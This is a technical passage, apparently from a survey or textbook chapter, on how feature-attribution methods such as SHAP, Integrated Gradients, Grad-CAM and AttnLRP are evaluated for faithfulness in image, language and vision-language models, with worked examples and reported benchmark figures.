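The deletion test removes an image's highest-scoring pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the model's predicted probability for the class. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes an example from the RISE experiments in which covering about 4% of an image's pixels changed the predicted class.

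The two tests can disagree even for the small model, 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros:

| Order | Output during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Output during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5.5 | 0, 2, 2, 5 | 6.5 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 0, 0, 2, 5 | 4.5 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 5, 2, 2, 0 | 6.5 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 5.5 |

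The best order for deletion is the worst for insertion. Removing x2 alone eliminates the 3 units that it produces with x3, so the best deletion order removes one of the pair first, then x1, then the other. Adding x2 alone doesn't change the output, so the best insertion order starts with x1. The Shapley values (2, 1.5, 1.5) rank x1 first, and gradient × input (2, 3, 3) ranks it last. Neither method gives the best deletion order, because that would require different scores for x2 and x3, which are interchangeable.

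Both tests also use only the order of the scores, so scores of (100, 1, 1) would get the same result as the Shapley values.

For images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharply focused maps and insertion favours more spread-out ones. With a finer grid, the paper's own method improved its deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090, but its insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Changing the size of the patches a method scores can therefore improve its result on one test while worsening it on the other.

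Removing pixels also creates off-manifold inputs, so the network's confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion partly because the first few deletions leave the image close to the original photograph. Blurring the removed areas makes the images less strange, but, as with a blurred baseline, it barely changes areas of uniform colour, so those areas have little effect on the result.

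The replacement value can also favour particular methods. A test that replaces absent pixels with black favours an attribution method that does the same, because the method computed its scores from similarly altered images. Chen and colleagues' test of marginal SHAP scores on loan applications had the same bias.

### Removing features and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to the altered images being unlike the training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour, then tested a ResNet-50 classifier with and without retraining it on the altered images.

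| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, original network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, network retrained on such images | 63.53% |

The photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it. A deletion curve for that network would have suggested that almost all the important information was gone.

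ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution has identified useful pixels. The benchmark includes two controls that don't depend on the model, a random ranking and an edge detector.

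"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. When features were removed in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, the model's accuracy without retraining fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

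On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than ranking pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than a single map. Two variants did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. Both discard the sign of each pixel's attribution, so they can't show whether the pixel raised or lowered the class score.

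ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to train about 1,350 networks to cover 18 methods, five levels of removal, three datasets and five repetitions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used only small images because retraining on ImageNet would have taken too long. In that experiment, Grad-CAM was one of the best methods, and Integrated Gradients again did poorly.

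More seriously, ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. In the copied-feature example, giving all the credit to x1 is faithful to a model that uses only x1. But if we remove x1 and retrain, the new model can use the copy and lose no accuracy, so the attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they test several levels of removal partly for this reason. The problem is probably common in photographs, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. ROAR mainly measures whether an attribution finds information that the rest of the data can't replace, which may differ greatly from the information the original model used.

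Retraining can also let the network learn from the removal itself. If a map covers a dog precisely, replacing the highest-scoring pixels with grey leaves a dog-shaped hole. A retrained network could recognise the dog from that shape, so an accurate map would get a poor result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) notes that later researchers found fixed replacement values could distort results. This led to alternatives such as ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills in the removed pixels with values more like those in real images.

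### Tasks with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing a task where they know which features a successful model must use, as Frye and colleagues did with their artificial outliers.

To test saliency maps, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits, then trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. The images were the same for both networks, but a correct map should highlight the added shape for the first and the digit for the second. The maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted these regions, and they also differed from the maps for a random network.

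They then paired photographs from two groups of five classes, such as an espresso from the first group and a baboon from the second. The photograph from the first group could be on either side, and its class was always the correct label. In the examples they show, both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, while the maps for an untrained network covered both photographs.

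These results are good evidence that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye. The photograph network was only 77% accurate, so it may have relied partly on the wrong photograph. Planted answers also show only which object a map should highlight, not which parts of it the network used or how much each part contributed. A map that outlined the whole espresso cup would look correct even if the network used only the handle.

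### When the tests disagree

Guided backpropagation did badly on the original randomisation test. But it and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image. They averaged results over 1,000 photographs, so a few unusual images are unlikely to explain the difference.

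Deletion and insertion can also favor different methods in practice. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compares several methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. RISE scored much better than a version of layer-wise relevance propagation on insertion, 0.50 against 0.28, but worse on deletion, where lower is better, 0.044 against 0.014. Sarpong and Commey similarly report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

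These disagreements don't necessarily mean that one of the tests is wrong, because each measures something different. Randomisation measures dependence on the weights, deletion measures how quickly a prediction collapses, and insertion measures how quickly it recovers. Researchers create confusion when they call all of these "faithfulness" and report only one. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classifies the randomisation test under fidelity, although passing it shows only that an attribution depends on the weights, which is a much weaker property.

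### Changing the test in a breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues showed how much the details of a single test can matter. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches of the 116 test scans in order of importance and recorded the network's confidence after each 5% was removed.

They replaced the patches with very dark values, very bright values or the lowest intensity in the scan. They also used attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch, so it needs no replacement value. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which control how much information passes between patches.

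| Method | Dark | Lowest intensity | Bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With dark patches, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The dark patches had values well outside the range of the real scans, so removing any patch this way probably disrupted the network about equally. Without the random row, a reader might mistake 0.346 for a strong result.

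Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement value. Their figures support this less clearly for the two best methods, whose confidence intervals overlap in every column. The replacement value has a much larger effect on how far the methods are from random.

The ranking of methods also changes with the part of the curve measured. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336 over the whole deletion curve. Over the first 30% of patches, which matter most to someone looking at the brightest part of a map, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.110 against 0.117. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion.

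The choice of class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM explains a particular class, such as "malignant", whereas raw attention weights are the same for every class. To compare them more fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes.

| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
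| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention in the last layer | not applicable | 0.407 |

In the averaged versions, Gradient Attention Rollout lost its clear advantage over raw attention, and Grad-CAM came much closer to the random score of 0.512. Much of their success therefore seems to come from targeting a specific class. But the averaged versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, so the choice of class may not account for the whole difference.

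Poolpol and colleagues say patch size can also affect such tests, but they did not vary it. Their classifier was only 57% accurate. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, since an attribution should be faithful to a bad model too, but the ranking may differ for a better one.

### Controls and comparisons between networks

A random control is easy to include and gives a baseline for judging the other scores. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for models that take graphs as input, such as molecules or networks of financial transactions. It tests whether the parts of a graph that an attribution selects support the prediction better than randomly chosen parts do.

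Another test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a different class. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses this test to evaluate explanations of satellite and aerial images. Guided backpropagation would do badly on it for the photograph of a cat and a dog. But similar maps are not always a fault, because the model's scores for two classes may depend on the same pixels.

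Test scores also depend on how researchers trained the network. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, applied Grad-CAM to networks they had trained in different ways on the same images. Some had learned to classify images in the usual way, and others to place images of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. Grad-CAM's maps tended to get better faithfulness scores for the second group, although the maps differed less from class to class.

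It is hard to tell from such scores whether the maps describe the second group of networks better or those networks respond differently to missing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret tested every network's maps on a single network, which reduces this ambiguity.

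## Attribution in language models

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens and returns a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next. The user has to choose which of these tens of thousands of logits to explain, what to count as a feature, and how to remove a feature.

### Which output to explain

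The simplest output to explain is the logit of the token the model produced. But after "The capital of France is", the logit for "Paris" may be high partly because the prompt raises the logits of city names in general, including "Lyon". As with image classes, explaining the difference between the two logits cancels the contributions they share.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such contrasts to study errors. In one case, they asked a small model for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, but it wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. They explained the logit of the comma minus the logit of "and", so words with positive scores favoured the comma and words with negative scores favoured "and".

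A contrast requires a token where the answer went wrong and a replacement that would have corrected it. In each of four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues found such a pair for only 17% to 41% of the failures. In most of the other failures, no single replacement corrected the answer. The choice of replacement seemed to matter less. When they tried other replacements for 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

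Another option is to explain the whole answer through its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by comparing two such probabilities:

score = log [P(answer given the prompt) / P(answer given the prompt with that token unknown)]

For the second probability, they average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the words on both sides. Suppose "France" is removed from a question about the capital of France, and only "France" (20%) or "Germany" (80%) could fill the gap. If the model answers "Paris" 90% of the time for France and 1% of the time for Germany, the average is 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.01 = 18.8%. The score of "France" is log(0.9/0.188), or about 1.57.

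This is the conditional rule applied to one token at a time. If the prompt mentioned France twice, each mention would score close to zero, because the missing one could be predicted from the other. The exact average also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, scoring each token requires computing the answer's probability for 50,000 versions of the prompt.

### How to remove text

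Software can delete a token, set its embedding to zero, stop the model from attending to it, or replace it with a token from another text. The resulting inputs are rare in most language models' training, and the choice of method can greatly affect the results. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that received the most attention from GPT-2 in 100 sentences from film reviews. When they deleted the other tokens, the remaining ones preserved the prediction better than random selections of the same size 59.8% of the time. When they replaced the other tokens with an "unknown" symbol, this fell to 12.9%.

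One solution is to train the model on incomplete text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that learns by reconstructing texts in which a mask symbol replaces random tokens. Masking a token for an explanation therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, which makes its output more meaningful, but the user still has to choose how to divide joint effects among tokens. Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

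### Scoring passages instead of tokens

When a model answers questions from retrieved documents, knowing which passage mattered is often more useful than knowing which token did. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests four methods that can score passages. One, ContextCite, removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model that gives most passages a score of zero. Another, AttriBoT, approximates the effect of removing each passage on its own.

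Trinh and colleagues compared how each method ranked passages before and after they fine-tuned the model on text containing some of the same information. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the two rankings had a similarity of 0.36 to 0.43, where identical rankings score 1. They consider this a failure because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content.

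If the fine-tuned model would give the same answer without the passage, a low attribution score correctly describes the passage's effect on the model. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the passage is irrelevant and discard it, because a reader needs it to check the answer.

### The cost of a long prompt

In one benchmark that Tan and colleagues used, the model carries out tasks with software tools, and the inputs average 12,374 tokens. If each token is a feature, KernelSHAP would need about 124,000 runs of the model to explain one output with ten coalitions per feature, as in Musco and Witter's tests.

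In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed KernelSHAP on a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input. Explaining one answer took 23.4 seconds with 1,500 coalitions and 3.3 seconds with 200. These times were measured after they grouped neighbouring image patches to reduce the number of features, since a single image can take up more than a thousand tokens. They also trained a small network, Seq2SHAP, to predict Shapley values from the model's internal activations. It took 0.13 seconds per answer and needed two runs of the vision-language model. A summary of its scores correlated at about 0.99 with the same summary from KernelSHAP, but this does not show how accurate the individual token scores were.

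Grouping tokens can make it practical to calculate even exact Shapley values. A prompt divided into 12 sections has only 4,096 coalitions. However, the choice of groups affects the scores. For the model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. If we merge x1 and x2 into one feature, the merged feature and x3 get 1/2 each, so x3's score rises although its role has not changed. Merging two sentences of a prompt could raise the score of a third in the same way.

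Another way to save computation is to assume that few groups of features interact. A prompt with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs of sentences, but perhaps only a handful have a joint effect on the answer. A regression that favours solutions with few nonzero terms can then find those effects from a modest sample of coalitions. Dividing each joint effect equally among the features involved gives the Shapley values. ContextCite uses a simple version, with one term per passage and no interactions. If the model has many interactions, the regression will miss some and the scores will be wrong.

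### Gradients in transformers

Gradient methods require less computation, but plain gradients work poorly in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In a transformer, attention layers update each position with a weighted average of information from other positions. The softmax function computes the weights from attention scores, so they saturate as class probabilities do. The gradient through a weight nearly vanishes when the weight is close to 1, meaning that the model is attending almost entirely to one token.

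Attention then multiplies each weight by a value vector. Because both depend on the text, gradient × input counts their product twice, as it does for 3·x2·x3.

Normalization layers, which divide a list of activations by a measure of its overall size, cause a different problem. For example, the activations (3, 4) have length 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the first output is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient × input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. These add up to 0 instead of the output's value, 0.6. They have to cancel because doubling both activations would leave the output unchanged.

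AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the backward pass in three places:

- **Normalization:** it treats the divisor as a constant, so in the example the first activation gets the whole 0.6.
- **Products:** it halves the relevance passed to each factor, so x2 and x3 get 1.5 each.
- **Softmax:** it uses the ordinary gradient, and a bias term absorbs whatever is left over.

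For softmax, the relevance passed to an attention score is:

score · (relevance of its weight − weight · total relevance of all the weights)

Suppose two attention scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1, and the first weight has a relevance of 1.8 while the second has none. The first score then receives a relevance of 2.2 · (1.8 − 0.9 · 1.8), or about 0.4, and the remaining 1.4 goes to the bias. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that softmax outputs are positive even when all the inputs are zero, so the inputs don't account for the whole output.

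AttnLRP therefore doesn't satisfy completeness. Jantsch and colleagues use the same softmax rule in their method, LTP. They measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the logit for 200 factual prompts, on a normalised scale where 0 is a perfect match. The gap was 0.73 for LTP and 1.01 for gradient × input, so neither method's scores are reliable as shares of the logit.

### Three comparisons from 2026

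Tan and colleagues tested AttnLRP on 60 errors by language models. They masked the highest-scoring input tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. CP-LRP, a related method, treats attention weights as constants.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

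Tan and colleagues use AttnLRP but did not develop it, so their comparison is more credible than one by its inventors. For the Shakespearean itinerary, both relevance methods highlighted "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient highlighted words such as "Japan". But the table has no random control, so we can't tell how many randomly chosen tokens would have been enough to remove the error. Removing an error also doesn't mean the model then chose the right token.

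Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting token embeddings to zero. They measured how much of the correct token's probability remained when they removed the highest-scoring tokens, and how much remained when they kept only those. The table shows the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

| Method | Factual recall | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
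|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain gradients did about as well as a random order. Averaging the attention weights, which needs no backward pass, beat Integrated Gradients on all three tasks. LTP ranked first, but its own developers ran the test and included neither SHAP nor AttnLRP. The test therefore doesn't show whether LTP is better than AttnLRP, from which it took its softmax rule.

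Both comparisons use a single way of removing text. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English tasks using two removal methods, either deleting the low-scoring tokens or replacing them with tokens from other texts. For each input, they compared the highest-scoring 20% of tokens with 50 random selections of the same size, and counted a win rate above 55% as evidence of faithfulness. Changing the removal method reversed this verdict in 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention.

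The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Attribution | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention looks slightly better than the gradient with deletion, but worse than choosing tokens at random with replacement. Replacement can also make attention look better. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate for attention rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement.

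Basu and Chakraborty also report that attributions did worse than random in 18 of 56 tests with deletion, 14 of which used gradients. Some of these win rates, such as 49.6%, are too close to 50% to establish that the attributions were worse than random. They did not test SHAP or AttnLRP, so the study doesn't show how much the results for those methods depend on the removal rule. For three of the models, they also measured how closely attributions matched the words people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. The match had almost no correlation with the win rate, further evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are different.

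### Scoring parts of the network

The same methods can score a model's internal parts, such as its attention heads. Activation patching measures a part's effect directly by running the model on two prompts, copying one activation from the second run into the first, and recording how the output changes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one takes 1,024 runs, and testing individual neurons takes far more.

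Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass:

(activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) · gradient of the output with respect to that activation

This is gradient × input with an internal activation as the feature and its value on the second prompt as the baseline. If the baseline is zero, it is gradient × activation. Like gradient × input, it fails when the model saturates.

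Jantsch and colleagues repeated their removal test on attention heads and neurons. Attribution patching scored 81.4 on factual recall and 84.4 on completing a sentence with the right person's name. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.8 and 92.9. LTP, their own method, scored 123.5 and 86.9, which is better than this simple ranking on the first task but worse on the second.

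Learning which parts of a network matter may work better than estimating it from gradients. Arora and colleagues trained a ranking of the parts so that the model keeps its behaviour when only the top-ranked ones remain intact. They report an average score of 5.6 on a public benchmark with a hidden test set, against 1.95 for the next best entry. The ranking shows which parts to keep, but it doesn't divide the output among them.

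### Importance and direction

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers use these numbers as features because many respond to a recognisable topic or type of word. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the features that affect a model's behaviour.

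Xie and Al-Moubayed took 32,768 such features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small and used them to train two classifiers, or probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used SHAP to explain the probes. To measure each feature's actual effect, they set it to zero (ablation) or increased it (steering) inside GPT-2, and recorded how this changed the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

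The evaluation separates importance, the size of a feature's effect, from direction, whether the feature raises or lowers the output. The table gives rank correlations between scores and steering effects for 116 features.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP score, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Average SHAP score, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

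Only 0.26, 0.41 and 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP therefore only weakly indicated which features had large effects, and it did not reliably indicate the direction of those effects.

The poor result for direction was predictable, at least for the linear probe, where a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and the background average. Over many sentences of the same kind, that difference averages close to zero, so the sign of the average depends mostly on chance differences between the two samples.

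Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, and Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them using ablation. Among features active in a sentence, the correlation for direction was 0.14 with the linear probe and 0.09 with the neural-network probe, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the average scores. For importance, the average scores did better with the neural-network probe, at 0.37 compared with 0.08.

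In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only word expressing sentiment from a sentence. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an addition, but only 52% of the time after a deletion, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

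Some of these weak results may come from the probes rather than SHAP. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without affecting the words GPT-2 produces next. A low correlation therefore shows that explaining a probe is a poor way to predict the effects of editing the model, but SHAP may still describe the probe accurately.

### Whether vision-language models use the image

Asked about the colour of a banana that is visibly not yellow, a vision-language model may still answer "yellow". Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used Shapley values to measure this reliance on expectations learned from text. Their features are the tokens of the question and blocks of the image. The value function measures how close a coalition S brings the model to the answer it would give from the text alone:

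v(S) = D(text-only answer, answer with no features) − D(text-only answer, answer with S)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A positive score means that a feature moves the model towards its text-only answer. A summary score, LPB, is the average score of the question tokens minus a credit if the image moves the model away from that answer.

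In a test of nine models on images that contradict common sense, the answers were sorted into ten equal groups by LPB. Accuracy fell from 96% in the group with the lowest scores to 15% in the group with the highest. LPB predicted errors much less well on two sets of ordinary photographs. For one model, a wrong answer had a higher LPB than a right one only 63% of the time on one set and 64% on the other.

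The benchmark's images contradict what a model would predict from the text, so an answer close to the text-only one is usually wrong. This makes a strong relationship between LPB and errors likely. By completeness, the Shapley values add up to v for the full input, which we can calculate by running the model with all the features, with none, and with the text alone. That total, without being divided among tokens, might predict errors nearly as well as LPB.

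Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models with a penalty for high LPB. Accuracy on the strange images was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than after the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight models improved. This suggests that LPB measures something useful about how the models use images. But to save computation, the penalty treated the whole text as one feature and the whole image as another, so the improvement is not evidence that the scores of individual tokens are accurate.

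## What attributions cannot show about changes to an input

A positive SHAP value or Integrated Gradients score for income does not imply that a higher income would raise the prediction. Nor does a score of zero imply that the model ignores the feature.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could tell from a SHAP chart which features had mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the applicant's score. But four also used the chart to predict what would happen if a feature increased. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should raise them.

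That reasoning can fail even for a linear model. In the model that adds 2 points of risk per missed payment, the applicant's three missed payments received a score of −2 when compared with rejected applicants, but another missed payment would still add 2 points. Sarpong and Commey found published papers claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. In this example, that claim would wrongly predict a 2-point drop.

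People also infer the direction of a feature's effect from charts that don't show it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an earlier user study, participants saw only how much a model relied on each feature, but they inferred whether the feature had raised or lowered a particular prediction.

### One score and three slopes

Suppose a model's only feature is income. The baseline is $20,000, where the output is 30, and the applicant earns $40,000, where the output is 50. Completeness requires income to score 20, because there is no other feature to share the difference. These three models all fit that description:

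| How the output changes with income | Score of income | Output at $41,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 point per $1,000 throughout | 20 | 51 |
| Rises by 2 points per $1,000 up to $35,000, then falls by 2 | 20 | 48 |
| Rises by 2 points per $1,000 up to $30,000, then stays flat | 20 | 50 |

A small raise would help the applicant under the first model, hurt them under the second and do nothing under the third. The score is the same for all three because it depends only on the model's outputs at the baseline and at the applicant's input. Integrated Gradients uses slopes, but it averages them over the whole path between those two points, and that average is 1 point per $1,000 in each case.

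A score of zero doesn't show the slope either. If a fourth model's output falls from 50 to 40 as income goes from $20,000 to $30,000, then rises back to 50 at $40,000, income scores zero even though the output at $40,000 is rising by 1 point per $1,000.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about hypothesis tests. In their setup, a user knows the input, the baseline and the attribution, but knows only that the model belongs to some large class. The user must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, such as "a slightly higher income raises the output" and "a slightly higher income lowers it". A test is any rule, possibly randomized, for making that choice from the attribution.

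A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a rise when the output rises, and its specificity is the probability that it rules out a rise when the output falls. Each is the lowest such probability across the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the attribution and randomly answers "rises" 60% of the time has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 40%. With random guessing, the two always add up to 100%.

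The theorem states that no test has a total above 100% if the attribution method is complete and linear. The first and second models in the table produce the same attribution, so any rule based on it must treat them alike. If a rule answers "rises" with 90% probability for a score of 20, it is right 90% of the time about the first model and 10% of the time about the second, for a total of 100%.

Even when a model has more features, the scores don't show whether raising income would raise or lower its output. In an additive model, a complete and linear method such as marginal SHAP computes each feature's score from that feature's part of the formula alone. We can therefore replace the income part with one that has the opposite slope but gives income the same score, and every feature's score stays the same.

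The proof needs a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs. Linear regression isn't rich enough: if we know that the model is linear, a score of 20 for an extra $20,000 reveals a slope of 1 point per $1,000. But a neural network needs only one ReLU to produce the second model:

30 + 2·(income − 20) − 4·ReLU(income − 35), with income in thousands

The baseline must also extend beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about, so that changes in the model's output elsewhere can offset its behaviour near the input. With background data instead of a single baseline, these changes must keep the average output the same, which is possible in a flexible model because its output can change at distant incomes. For SHAP, the proof covers the marginal rule. Conditional scores can give credit to features that the model doesn't use, so the parts of an additive model can't be scored separately.

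It would be a mistake to conclude from the theorem that the sign of a SHAP value is right only half the time for a typical model. The theorem concerns the worst case over a class. If a bank has built its model so that the output never falls as income rises, a user can rule out the second model in the table, but that knowledge comes from the bank and not from the score. (The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but concerns rankings of correlated features.)

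### Querying the model instead

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They used attributions to answer questions about how trained models responded to changes in their inputs, including whether a feature mattered locally and which way to change it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing, so the problem also occurs outside the contrived models in the proof.

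The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. For the three income models, the gradient is 1, −2 and 0 points per $1,000. These values correctly give the effect of a small enough raise, but not necessarily of a larger one.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. For example, we can learn how an income of $41,000 would affect a decision by entering that income and rerunning the model. This is harder when many features can change together, since five possible values for each of ten features make almost 10 million combinations. We can instead test a random sample. If 1% of the allowed changes would reverse a decision, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

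Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach that can require about 20,000 evaluations of the model, which is a lot for one question but far fewer than exact marginal SHAP can require. A finite number of queries can still miss a narrow region where the model behaves differently, and the results apply only to the range of changes sampled.

### Dropping features that score zero

Scientists often average the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard features with low averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found that this is not always safe, because a feature can have a marginal SHAP value of exactly zero for every possible input in the data even though the model's output on those inputs clearly depends on it.

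Their example uses points on a ring, but three rows of data are enough. Take the model f(x1, x2) = −x1 + 6·x1·x2, and suppose that these three inputs are equally common and no others occur:

| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is −x1 in every row, and x2 has the same value in the first two rows, yet x2 gets all the credit. For the first row, adding x1 to an empty coalition raises the average output from 0 to 1, because the marginal rule sometimes combines x1 = 1 with x2 = 1, where the output is 5. Adding x1 after x2 lowers the output from 0 to −1, so the two contributions cancel. An analyst who dropped x1 because its attributions are zero would lose the only feature needed to compute the output.

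Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that zero scores justify dropping a feature when they are zero for every combination of values that the features take separately, including combinations that never occur together. In the example, x1 scores 3 at (1, 1), so this test correctly keeps it. Analysts can produce such combinations by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores. After shuffling, a small average score also guarantees that removing the feature has a small effect. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, even if its estimates of the true SHAP values are poor.

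This test is safe but can keep unnecessary features. Suppose the model's output is x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 in the real data. Then x1 has nonzero scores on the shuffled data, even though x2 could replace it on every real input.

### A score for the feature that changes nothing

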